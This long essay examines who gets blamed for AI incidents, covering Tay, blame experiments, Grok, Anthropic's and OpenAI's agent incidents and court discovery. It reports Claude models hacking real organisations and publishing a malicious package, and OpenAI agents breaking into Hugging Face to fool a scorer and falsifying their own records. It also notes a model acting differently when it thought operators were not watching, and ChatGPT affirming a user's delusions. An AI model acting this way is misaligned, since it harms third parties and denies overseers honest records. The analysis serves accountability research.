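- In accidental crises, such as an equipment fault, people hold it somewhat responsible.
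- In preventable crises, where employees made a mistake or managers knowingly took a risk, people hold it most responsible.

According to this theory, a company can deny a false rumour or play down an accident, but after a preventable crisis it should apologise and offer compensation. If it has had similar crises before, people will hold it more responsible, so it should respond more generously.

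AI companies have unusual freedom in how they explain an incident, because outsiders often don't know which group it belongs to. "Users attacked our chatbot" describes a victim crisis, "an error occurred after an update" an accidental one, and "we tested too little" a preventable one. The same bad reply could fit all three. A company that chooses among these explanations therefore influences how responsible it looks, which the theory treats as the starting point.

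Prahl and Goh (2021) studied 23 AI failures, what the companies said about them, and the media coverage that followed. They found that several standard responses can be effective, while others tend to fail. They also noticed an emerging strategy in which a company eases a crisis by taking advantage of uncertainty about who is accountable for an AI system. Twenty-three cases is a small sample for comparing several strategies, and companies don't choose their responses at random. If companies apologize after the worst failures, the apologies may appear to cause bad coverage that the failures themselves caused.

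A company can also blame the algorithm. Srinivasan (2021), in *When Algorithms Fail*, drew on research into how people perceive minds and hypothesised that consumers react less negatively to a brand after an algorithm's error than after a human one. If so, a company may do better by blaming its software than its engineers, even though it is responsible for both. Amazon did the reverse when its coding agent Kiro deleted a live system, calling the cause "user error" and "not AI". But Amazon sells Kiro, so it had a commercial reason to blame an engineer's settings.

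### Whom people blamed for Tay

Four days after Tay's launch, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, published *Tay the Racist Chatbot* (Scherer, 2016), a post about the headlines. Scherer wrote that the media had "overwhelmingly focused" on the people who talked to Tay and not on those who designed it. His sample of headlines was small and he picked it himself. He also conceded that most of the articles stated or implied that Microsoft should have seen the problem coming, so the headlines were more one-sided than the articles.

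Scherer was willing to treat designers fairly leniently, since limiting what a system can learn may also keep it from learning good things. But he saw practical problems with blaming the people it learns from. Tay sent nearly 100,000 tweets in less than a day, so tracing a remark to its source could be very hard. If Tay had learned a habit from thousands of small contributions, it might be unfair to hold any one contributor responsible. People can also teach a system something bad without meaning to, or without knowing that it is learning from them.

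Suárez-Gonzalo, Mas-Manchón and Guerrero-Solé (2019), in *Tay is you. The attribution of responsibility in the algorithmic culture*, had three people code 56 English and Spanish news stories about Microsoft's chatbot Tay. Twitter users were presented as responsible in 40% of the stories and Microsoft in 17%. A third of the stories treated Tay itself as the victim, like a human or a "baby robot", while only 12% counted the women and the ethnic and religious groups it had insulted among those harmed.

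Suárez-Gonzalo and colleagues conclude that the press adopted Microsoft's account. They give their sample period as April to November 2016, which would mean that every story appeared after the company's apology of 25 March. If so, many newspapers repeated Microsoft's description of an attack but left out its admission of a critical oversight. When a company admits fault and blames users in the same statement, the blame may get more attention than the admission.

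Members of the public often blamed neither Microsoft nor the users involved. Neff and Nagy (2016), in *Talking to Bots*, read 1,000 tweets about Tay, each from a different person, and found two main themes. In one, Tay was a victim that reflected the worst of humanity, or of millennials. One person asked why Microsoft should apologise when Tay "just held up a mirror". In the other, Tay was a threat, and people compared it to the killer machines in the *Terminator* films.

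Neff and Nagy do not say how many tweets fell under each theme, so we cannot tell from their study which reaction was more common. They also selected tweets about Tay's behaviour and personality, which may have left out people who wanted to talk about Microsoft's decisions. They do quote one such critic, the designer Caroline Sinders, who wrote that if a bot "can be taught to be racist, that's a design flaw". Neff and Nagy find neither popular explanation satisfying, and argue that Tay's posts came from the software and its users acting together.

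### Adding a negligent developer

Experiments can show more clearly what changes people's minds, because the researchers control the facts. Carro and Lagnado's story about an AI that hacks bank accounts comes from five online experiments with British and American participants, 50 in the first and about 160 in each of the others. Participants rated how much each party was to blame, how much it had caused the loss, and how well it could have foreseen the loss.

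The third experiment reversed the roles, with the AI giving the instruction and Brown doing the hacking. When the instruction was an explicit order to hack the bank, Brown received almost the same average blame for giving it (86.8) as for carrying it out (87.1). The AI scored 47.5 for obeying such an order and 57.3 for giving one. Participants seem to have been more willing to blame a human than an AI for the same act.

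The fourth experiment added a negligent developer. In the version with a malicious user, the developer's tests had shown that the AI could suggest attacks on banks, but the developer released it anyway to beat competitors. In the version where Brown only asked for money, the developer had not done enough security testing, and Brown had gone grocery shopping while the AI worked. The table compares the ratings from this experiment with those from the second, which did not mention a developer.

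| Average blame, 0 to 100 | User | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| User asks only for money; no developer mentioned | 49.7 | 73.7 | – |
| User asks only for money; negligent developer | 36.4 | 68.5 | 82.2 |
| User orders the hacking; no developer mentioned | 86.7 | 47.4 | – |
| User orders the hacking; negligent developer | 87.5 | 49.2 | 77.8 |

Learning about the developer's negligence lowered the innocent user's blame by about 13 points but did not lower the malicious user's. Participants rated the developer's blame at about 80 in both versions. They were not dividing a fixed amount of blame, so they could condemn both the malicious user and the developer. They also thought the developer was better able to foresee the loss than the malicious user who ordered it (80.8 against 71.3). These results are discouraging for a company that hopes to clear its name by proving that a user was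 malicious, but the developer's conduct also differed between the versions, so the comparison is not clean.

Carro and Lagnado say that adding the developer reduced the responsibility people assigned to the user but not to the AI. The evidence for that contrast is fairly weak, because the drop in blame for the innocent user was barely statistically significant and was not significantly larger than the drop for the AI in a direct test. The developer was also negligent in both versions, so the experiment cannot show whether a careful developer would have had the same effect.

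Part of the fall may come from giving people another party to rate. In the fifth experiment, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. The innocent user's blame fell to 28.2, even though the scenario included no new wrongdoer.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that human operators can take the blame for an automated system's failures even though they had little control over them. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

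One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators made the accident worse by shutting off pumps that were supplying cooling water. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times ran a front-page headline blaming human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the crucial water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which misled them. Managers had also known for weeks about problems with the blocked pipe that started the accident, and had kept the reactor running.

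Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone fits the Amazon engineer whose permissions Kiro used better than it fits the people who baited Tay. The engineer was the nearest human to a system other people had designed, whereas the Tay users were trying to make it misbehave. A user who gets a harmful answer to an ordinary question could also become a moral crumple zone if the company calls the question an attack.

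Awad and Levine (2020) asked participants to assign blame in stories where either a human or a machine drives a car and the other is supposed to step in if the driver makes a mistake. When a pedestrian died after only one of them made a mistake, participants mostly blamed that one. When both made mistakes, participants blamed the human more than the machine.

Having a human as backup seems to have reduced the blame placed on the machine. In the first experiment, with 786 participants, a machine that was driving got an average score of 68 for blame and causal responsibility if its backup was another machine, but 57 if the backup was a human, even though it had done the same thing in both cases.

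The size of this effect varied widely. The human scored about 17 points higher than the machine in the first two experiments and about 11 points higher in one that used realistic newspaper articles. In a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans, the difference was statistically significant but under three points. A bias that small would probably matter less to a jury than the facts of the crash.

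### What could reconcile the findings

Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed a negligent developer far more than an innocent user, while Awad and Levine's blamed drivers more than cars and their makers. Carro and Lagnado also cite two studies in which people blamed humans less than automated vehicles. Differences in what the human did wrong may explain some of the disagreement. In Awad and Levine's key stories, the human had a duty to prevent the death and failed. In Carro and Lagnado's, the innocent user had asked for money and failed to supervise a system that then chose to commit a crime. When the user ordered the crime, Carro and Lagnado's participants also blamed him most.

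Blame probably also depends on what people know about the developer. Carro and Lagnado told participants that the developer had tested too little, or had released the AI despite what its tests found. After a real accident, the public usually learns such things late, if at all. When a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018, the local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the safety driver. Two months later, federal investigators reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and that automatic braking that might have prevented the death was switched off.

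Elish gives a counterexample that supports this explanation. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. The press blamed the computer, not the technicians. The public first heard of the accidents nearly two years after the first overdose, and by then months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer. The technicians also had no way to see that the machine had malfunctioned, so it was hard to argue that they should have stepped in.

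A good test would vary, within the same story, whether the user did something wrong and whether participants learn what the developer knew. If this explanation is right, a developer benefits from giving its account early and keeping its test results private for as long as it can.

All these studies measure whom people blame, not who caused the harm. In the experiments, the researchers wrote the causes into the story. In the Tay studies, nobody outside Microsoft could check the causes, so the 40% of news stories that held users responsible are not evidence that users were the main cause.

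Public blame can still affect how safe products become. Awad and Levine point out that before the 1960s, American carmakers largely escaped liability when people were hurt inside their cars, because the blame went to careless drivers. Many of those drivers surely were careless, but a better-designed car could have reduced their injuries. Carmakers did not have to improve their designs until new laws required cars to protect their occupants in a crash.

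## How developers' own explanations have held up

A company often has to explain an incident within a day or two, before its engineers have read most of the logs. Some of these early explanations last for years, and others last less than a week. Google's first response to the "gorillas" label in 2015, for example, was still consistent with what former employees said eight years later. Comparing first accounts with later evidence is useful, but it favors companies whose records nobody else has seen, because nothing has come out to contradict their accounts.

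### Grok in 2025

In May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations. The next day, xAI said someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May, bypassing the company's review process. It promised to publish the bot's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, stop employees from changing them without review, and monitor replies around the clock.

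This explanation has broadly held up. A new instruction would explain why the bot suddenly raised the subject everywhere, even though users had not asked about it. But xAI did not name the person or publish the instruction, so outsiders could not check the claim that mattered most for blame, that the change was unauthorised. In February, after users found a line telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, an xAI co-founder had similarly blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI. If both accounts are true, xAI twice in three months let one person change what its chatbot said about politics.

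On 8 July Grok praised Hitler in public replies and called itself "MechaHitler". Musk wrote the next day that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please and be manipulated". He emphasised the users' role, though he also admitted that the bot complied too easily.

On 12 July xAI apologised and gave a different cause. It said an update to code upstream of the bot had added old instructions to its prompt at about 11 p.m. on 7 July. They stayed active for 16 hours, until the company switched the bot off. The added lines instructed Grok to tell it like it is, not to fear offending people who are politically correct, and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. xAI said it had identified the harmful lines by removing parts of the instructions and seeing what changed, a method called ablation.

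xAI had now conceded that its own instructions made Grok copy hateful users. Musk's description was not exactly false, since a bot with orders to match people's tone will be too compliant, but he had left out the orders. The new account still gave users a part, because it said the old code had made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts". It also said that the fault was independent of the underlying language model.

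Outsiders could check part of xAI's explanation. The prompts on GitHub showed that around 6 July xAI had told Grok not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they were well substantiated, and that it removed the line on 8 July. But xAI blamed different lines, which its code had added separately. Although publishing the prompts had been xAI's main remedy in May, someone reading them on the morning of 8 July would not have seen those lines.

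Grok's public posts were more useful. TechCrunch had reported on 6 July that Grok was complaining about the influence of Jewish executives in Hollywood, a day before the update said to have caused its behavior. After the apology, the historian Angus Johnston pointed out that in one of the most widely shared threads, Grok had introduced the antisemitism itself, with no earlier bigoted post to copy, and had persisted when users objected. The update may still have made Grok much worse, but it cannot explain the posts Grok wrote beforehand. Nor can copying users' tone explain the thread Johnston described, since no user had set that tone.

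It remains unclear whether the old instructions would have been enough to cause the incident without the line from 6 July, or without some tendency in the model. xAI did not publish its ablation results. A programmer could add the quoted lines to the version of Grok that xAI sells to developers, but would not know how closely the result matched the bot that ran on 8 July.

Another xAI explanation that month held up better. xAI's new model, Grok 4, sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own. On 15 July xAI said that the model, when asked what it thought, reasoned that xAI had made it and searched for what the company or Musk had said. Willison had already published a run in which Grok 4 answered a question about Israel and the Palestinians by searching X for Musk's posts. Outsiders could repeat the question and watch the search themselves, so they did not have to rely on xAI's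 account.

### Anthropic's revision

Anthropic changed its explanation of a set of incidents in 2026, although no outsider had disproved it. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, described tests in which Claude models had to break into a fictional company's machine and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and the models broke into the systems of three real organisations.

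No adversarial user was to blame for the incidents. Anthropic judged them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", the harness being the software that runs a test. It argued that the models had, perhaps reasonably, mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. It also criticised how far one model, Claude Mythos 5, went to publish a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed.

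In September Anthropic withdrew much of this explanation. It now thought that the models had been reckless and that their reasoning had been biased towards treating the internet as simulated. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". Nobody had doubted that Claude models carried out the attacks. Anthropic still thought that proper isolation would have prevented the attacks, so the misconfiguration remained a but-for cause, and the revision added the models' own behaviour as another.

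Most of the new evidence came from experiments on the Mythos 5 transcript. During the incident, the model kept writing that it was in a simulation. Researchers showed the results it had received to separate copies of the model, one at a time and without the history, and the copies judged 79% of them likely to come from real systems. In the original run, the model had clearly labelled only three results, about 1%, as signs of the real internet.

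They also edited the transcript just before the model committed to publishing the package, then reran it from that point many times. When the signs that the target was real were clearer, the share of runs in which the model acknowledged it might be rose from about 11% to 88%. But the model went ahead about 45% of the time either way. If it had acted because it believed nothing was real, weakening that belief should have made more difference. Only a flat statement that the machine was live on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of runs.

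In its July account, Anthropic noted that its newest model stopped once it recognised that its target was real, but warned that three incidents were not a controlled comparison. When researchers reran that model from points in its transcript, it usually continued the attack, so it may have stopped only by luck.

The July search also missed an incident. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs, but in August it found another set with internet access, and one of those runs contained a fourth break-in. It found them while assembling transcripts for an investigation by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, so preparing for the investigation improved Anthropic's account before METR had reported anything. A later scan of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

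The September assessment is still Anthropic's study of itself. AI models graded most of the results, and reruns that start partway through a transcript may continue bad behaviour already in it. Even so, Anthropic had first blamed a badly set up test and then voluntarily added that its model also behaved badly. The newer explanation is less flattering to the company, which is some reason to believe it. Anthropic also agreed to give METR an initial eight weeks, transcripts from outside the incident period, and access to employees who are allowed to share confidential information.

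### Why a model's stated reasons are weak evidence

The reasoning a model writes before it acts can be misleading evidence of fault, because it can leave out whatever influenced the result. In a 2023 experiment, Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice examples in which the correct answer was always A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible arguments for it that did not mention the pattern.

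Asking the model afterwards does not solve the problem. In one exchange, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When a researcher asked why it was proceeding, it called the 5% "a lazy hedge" and lowered the figure to 1 or 2%. In 56% of similar exchanges, it fell back on claiming that everything was certainly simulated, and it stopped or scaled back its actions in only 7%. It also acknowledged possible harm about twice as often (27% against 13%) when the question was presented as a private note its operators would not read.

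A chatbot can also repeat its maker's explanation. After Grok expressed doubt about the Holocaust's death toll in May 2025, it attributed this to a programming error on 14 May. That may have been right, but xAI's statement about 14 May had already spread widely on X, where Grok looks things up, so Grok's answer should not count as independent confirmation.

Written reasoning can mislead other software too. New monitors that Anthropic tested, which read a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated.

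A model's stated reasons are still useful as hypotheses, which an investigator can test by changing the supposed reason and running the model again. Claude Opus 4.7 had written that its target was a real company but must be part of the exercise. When researchers added signs that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often, which suggests that its assumption about permission affected its behaviour. The same kind of test gave much less support for treating Mythos 5's talk of a simulation as the reason for its actions.

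### Why did OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face?

OpenAI confirmed in July 2026 that the agents were its own, but accounts of why they attacked still differ. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, in which a model has to use a particular flaw in a program to obtain a secret string, or flag.

According to Lemieux and Abouzeid, Hugging Face concluded that the agents had apparently inferred that it hosted reference solutions and had tried to cheat. This is the natural reading of the company's logs, since an intruder who goes through datasets about a test seems to be looking for the answers. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, called Hugging Face's technical timeline "extremely detailed", but the company could see only what the agents did on its servers, not their reasoning.

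Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), investigators from METR and Redwood Research, could read the agents' reasoning. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they found that the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task within hours, well before the attack. But the agents had also read the paper describing the test, and concluded that a scorer would check their transcripts and fail them if they had not used the intended flaw. On this reading, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

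The investigators examined 100 agents that joined during the attack's busiest hour. An AI model tagged 97 of them as interested in the scorer, 89 as looking for solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. It labeled interest in the scorer as the main motive for about 60% and the search for solutions or records as the main motive for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these labels closely.

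OpenAI has given both explanations. Its technical report says the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online", much as Hugging Face had concluded. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which OpenAI published the same day, repeats this but adds that most agents already had the correct flag. It calls their efforts "a failed metagame", because OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked how they had obtained the flag, so they could have submitted it and passed.

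The agents seem to have already had the answers but expected their methods to be graded too, and to have broken into Hugging Face to find out how. Anyone who caught them would assume they had come for the answers, and some probably had. All three accounts agree that the agents were trying to cheat, but they need not all have had the same motive. The search for a way in began on 9 July with an agent interested in a dataset of earlier attempts at a related test. Hundreds of others joined two days later, after another agent had found a way in, and many had only a vague hope of learning something useful.

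The difference matters for prevention. If the agents wanted answers, developers should keep answers out of reach. If they were trying to satisfy an imaginary scorer, it might help to tell them how the real scorer works. OpenAI also stresses a third factor, that many tasks may have been impossible and the agents rarely gave up. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

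That figure is useful because it does not depend on what the agents wrote about their reasons. But it is only an association, and agents that worked longer were also more likely to join the board. The agents' behaviour also gives the scorer explanation some support. Several deliberately ruined their own attempts so that they could gather information about the scorer for others, which would make little sense if each had only wanted its own solution.

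A better test would rerun the same model after telling it that the scorer checks only the flag. If attacks became rare, the agents' mistake about the scorer would look like a but-for cause. Wijk and colleagues could not run this test because they could not query the main model, which OpenAI said was also unavailable to its own researchers.

### What six days inside OpenAI changed

The three investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices at the end of July but spent six, over three visits. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, which it attested were unredacted, and about 1.2 million entries from the message board. They spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits.

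OpenAI decided which dates Wijk and colleagues would examine, 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions about the agents' behaviour, including one that OpenAI had asked to add about whether the test itself had contributed. The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether safeguards had worked, and how well OpenAI had responded. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, except the general terms of the arrangement. Wijk and colleagues state that no unmarked redaction was important to their conclusions. They also disclose that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of their judgment calls in drafting.

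The investigators obtained a much more complete record by returning. On the first visit, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators later worked out that these covered only a minority of the agents' activity, and OpenAI's own check put the share at roughly 30%. For the third visit, OpenAI provided nearly 1,200 transcripts, including some repeats, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. To test whether this set was complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for their authors. They found the exact action that posted each of 93 messages, and a likely author for nearly all the rest.

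With the fuller set, they found that agents had falsified small parts of their own action records in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. Their earlier search for deception had missed this. The examples they saw were harmless and obvious tests, but anyone relying on the earlier drafts would not have known that agents had tampered with some of the evidence.

OpenAI's technical report seems to contradict the investigators' findings. It says that none of the attempts OpenAI observed affected "the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". Perhaps those logs differ from the transcripts the investigators read, or perhaps OpenAI meant attempts to rewrite earlier entries, which the investigators never saw succeed either. The investigators could not raise the discrepancy before publication because they had not seen OpenAI's report.

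They also relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts, many of which were millions of tokens long. The model they used, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

OpenAI's technical report says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board. It also says that on 27 June on-call staff had traced an alert to agents using such a board and had advised that the test did not need to stop. Both statements can be true if the news did not reach those leaders. OpenAI's later silence about the German wiki makes it natural to ask who knew what, but the investigators had no mandate to find out, which left the question to OpenAI.

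### Confidence in who acted and why

Lemieux and Abouzeid's *Deviant Machines* allows a rough comparison across incidents. They coded 18 incidents involving AI agents, publicly documented between February and September 2026, and separately rated their confidence in who had acted and in why. A high rating for the cause required a controlled comparison or independent corroboration. Their table groups the incidents into 16 rows, which break down as follows.

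| Confidence in who acted | Cause: high | Cause: medium | Cause: low |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Between high and medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Medium | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Low | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In 14 of the 16 rows, confidence about who acted is higher than confidence about the cause, and it is never lower. The only cause rated "high" comes from pricing experiments, in which researchers could vary the conditions. Hugging Face gets "high" for the actor and "medium (contested)" for the cause, and Anthropic's incidents get "high" and "medium (revised)".

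The gap comes partly from the method. A developer's admission can establish that its model acted, but Lemieux and Abouzeid do not accept a developer's word alone as strong evidence of why it acted. Most of the cases are also in the sample because a developer noticed and disclosed that its own agent had misbehaved, which nearly guarantees that the actor is known. The sample omits incidents that nobody noticed or that a company kept to itself, so the ratings cannot show how often outsiders could identify an agent.

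Lemieux and Abouzeid also left out misuse directed by humans, so their table cannot show how often developers are right to blame users. Only the blog post attacking the matplotlib maintainer has low confidence on both counts, and it is also the only case they describe as involving a deployed agent.

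## Getting the records through the courts

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI agreed to let outside investigators in, but it decided beforehand which weeks and questions they could cover. A court can order a company to hand over records whether or not the company agrees, and can penalise it for hiding or destroying them.

### How a lawsuit extracts evidence

In American federal courts, a company must preserve relevant records once it knows about a lawsuit or should expect one. Before then, it can usually delete them on its normal schedule. OpenAI has told a court that it keeps chats for 30 days after they are marked for deletion. A family that takes two months to discover a chatbot's part in a death may therefore be too late to save chats the user deleted. Lawyers often write to the company as early as they can to demand that it preserve its records.

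In the next stage, discovery, each side can demand documents, send written questions and question the other's witnesses under oath. A company must also name someone to testify on its behalf and prepare that person to do so. The judge can refuse a demand if the likely evidence does not justify the cost or the intrusion on other people's privacy. For sensitive material, the judge usually issues a protective order limiting who may read it, sometimes to lawyers and experts.

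If a company loses electronic records that it should have kept, the penalty depends on whether it meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence. If it did not, the judge may do only what is needed to repair any harm to the opponent, such as barring the company from relying on the records that survive. If it did, the judge can tell the jury to presume that the missing records were unfavourable to the company, which lawyers call an adverse inference. If a company disobeys a discovery order, the judge can also treat a disputed fact as proved against it.

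### Did The New York Times "hack" ChatGPT?

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for copying its articles to train AI models. Its complaint included examples of a model reproducing long passages almost word for word. OpenAI called such reproduction "a rare bug", then replied in February 2024 that the newspaper had paid someone to "hack" its products, using deceptive prompts and tens of thousands of attempts.

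OpenAI's defence in this case is the one Microsoft used for Copilot, that the output was real but the user had worked to get it. The examples in the complaint show only that the model could reproduce articles for someone trying to make it do so. The newspaper and other publishers asked for ordinary users' conversations to find out how often the model reproduced articles for them.

Some ordinary users break the rules too. For example, someone might paste in the first paragraph of an article and ask for the rest to avoid paying for a subscription. That is hardly hacking, and OpenAI could easily have foreseen it. Anyone reviewing the logs would need to separate at least three groups of users: those who asked for an article's text, those who got it without asking, and those who used elaborate tricks.

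The publishers wanted 120 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024 but accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. A sample of that size is enough to detect a rare fault. If one conversation in a million reproduced an article, a random sample of 20 million should contain about 20 examples. If the sample contained none, the publishers could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about one in 6.7 million. But a rate just below that limit could still produce about 1,500 copies in ten billion conversations.

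### The privacy objection

OpenAI then changed its mind about handing over the whole sample. According to National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026), it offered to search the sample and produce only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. It told the court that 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with the case. In its *Memorandum of Law* (2025), OpenAI argued that no federal district court had ever ordered disclosure of private information on this scale. The publishers, who file jointly as News Plaintiffs (2025), called the privacy concern "simply a pretext".

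The privacy concern deserves to be taken seriously, whatever OpenAI's motives were. People tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages, and the users in the sample had no part in the lawsuit. Removing names helps, but someone who describes their job, town and family may still be recognisable.

The 99.99% figure is a weaker argument. Calculating a rate requires a denominator, and OpenAI's search would have removed most of it. That figure also leaves 0.01% of the 20 million conversations, or 2,000.

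In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles the case's discovery disputes, ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million logs. Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. OpenAI had relied on an earlier case about wiretaps, but Stein distinguished secretly recorded phone calls from chats that users had voluntarily given to OpenAI. Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI Must Produce Millions of User Conversation Logs in Discovery* explains that he thought three safeguards were enough: the sample was a small part of the billions of logs, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a protective order limited who could see what remained.

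Stein also agreed with Wang that conversations without copied text were relevant, because they might support OpenAI's defence of fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's consent (*When Chats Become Evidence*, Data Privacy and Security Insider, 2026). If ChatGPT copies articles only for people who attack it, the full sample should be OpenAI's best evidence.

### Twenty million conversations, with gaps

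OpenAI had delivered a version of the sample in December 2025, but with more than 19 billion redactions, or over a thousand per conversation. Wang called it "unusable". A more readable version followed on 22 January 2026, about 25 months after The New York Times sued.

The publishers then argued that the sample was distorted. News Plaintiffs (2026), in a motion asking the court to punish OpenAI, say that the company let about 5% of the chosen conversations disappear and replaced them with others, and that it replaced another 731,402 because of what it called a processing error. The publishers put the total at 10%, although their figures for the two groups add up to closer to 9%.

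Replacing a tenth of a random sample does little harm if the lost conversations were typical. If they had reproduced articles ten times as often as the rest, the original sample's reproduction rate would have been (0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × 10) = 1.9 times the rate in the sample that the publishers received. Stein gave some reason to suspect such a difference in June 2025, when he upheld an order to preserve chats. He called it a "permissible inference" that some people would delete theirs because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). Nobody can check how large the difference was, because OpenAI says it cannot restore the deleted conversations.

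In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more collections, of 78 million and 10 million conversations. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog on AI copyright cases, quotes an order in which she also found that OpenAI's witness had not been properly prepared. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that the conversations in these collections date from before OpenAI added a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected text, so they could help show what the model did without it. Comparing them with later conversations would give only a rough estimate of how much copying the filter prevented, because OpenAI's models and users also changed. The two collections do not include chats in which ChatGPT looked up articles online, so the publishers depend mainly on the 20 million conversations for evidence of that kind of copying.

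The publishers' most serious allegation is that OpenAI misled the court. They say it claimed for two years that it had no practical way to search its logs for their articles, although staff on an internal project called Giraffe had already built tools to find copied text. OpenAI replied in August that the publishers had mischaracterised events and were complaining about routine discovery practice, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026). Wang's criticisms of the redactions and the witness give the publishers some support, but they are not a finding that OpenAI lied.

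As a penalty, the publishers want the court to bar OpenAI from using the sample and to find that ChatGPT's logs contain "substantial and systematic" copying of their work. That finding would bind the parties, but it would not measure the copying, because a judge could make it in response to OpenAI's misbehavior even if the true rate were tiny. According to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, the publishers were still waiting on 2 November 2026 for a ruling on summary judgment, which decides issues without a trial when the important facts are not in dispute. Nearly three years after the suit began, the public still cannot tell whether OpenAI was right about the hacking.

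### The Soelberg chats

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, at their home in Greenwich, Connecticut, and then himself. He had spent hundreds of hours talking to ChatGPT, which told him that his printer was a surveillance device and that his mother was monitoring him. Fortune (2025) reports these exchanges, citing a lawsuit that Adams's estate filed that December.

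Some of the chats are public because Soelberg posted them online. They show ChatGPT agreeing with his delusions, but they do not show him discussing killing his mother or himself. Adams's estate wanted the full history, and its lawyers say OpenAI declined to provide it. Adams had no account that her estate could export records from, so the estate depended on OpenAI for the rest of the chats.

OpenAI's reasons are less clear. Particle's *Estate Sues OpenAI and Microsoft, Alleging ChatGPT Fueled Murder-Suicide*, a machine-written summary, says that OpenAI cited a separate confidentiality agreement, but not who made it or what it covered. A company shouldn't give a dead man's private conversations to everyone who asks, but this request came from the estate of the person he killed, and a protective order could have kept the chats out of public view.

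The missing chats could help either side. Soelberg might have told ChatGPT what he was planning, or ChatGPT might have urged him many times to see a doctor. OpenAI's refusal to release the chats is weak evidence of what they contain, since companies often withhold records until a court orders their release. If OpenAI disobeyed such an order, or destroyed the chats, the court could then draw conclusions from their absence.

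In *Order Re* (2026), Judge Murphy grouped the Adams estate's case with Raine and others in California's state courts. Soelberg's own estate has sued separately in federal court. OpenAI asked that court to dismiss or pause the case in favour of the Adams case, but Chief Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) explains that the state case is about whether ChatGPT contributed to the killing, and the federal case is about whether it contributed to the suicide. Seeborg doubted that the first would resolve everything in the second. Hagens Berman, the law firm for Soelberg's estate, quotes from his order. Neither ruling decided who should get the chats, but the estates can now ask for them in two courts.

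Courts can order the release of chat records quickly when the danger is immediate, but they can also refuse. In April, a California judge gave OpenAI four days to hand an alleged stalker's chat logs to lawyers for the woman who said he was threatening her, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. In a New York case that became public in June, a judge blocked a demand for a user's ChatGPT records because the user had been researching and preparing a lawsuit, and the law protects that work. The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* (2026) calls the decision one of the first of its kind.

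### Benavides v. Tesla

A car crash is the clearest example of records recovered by an outsider helping a jury divide the blame. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, switched on. He bent down to find his phone, and the car ran a stop sign and a red light at about 62 miles an hour. It hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

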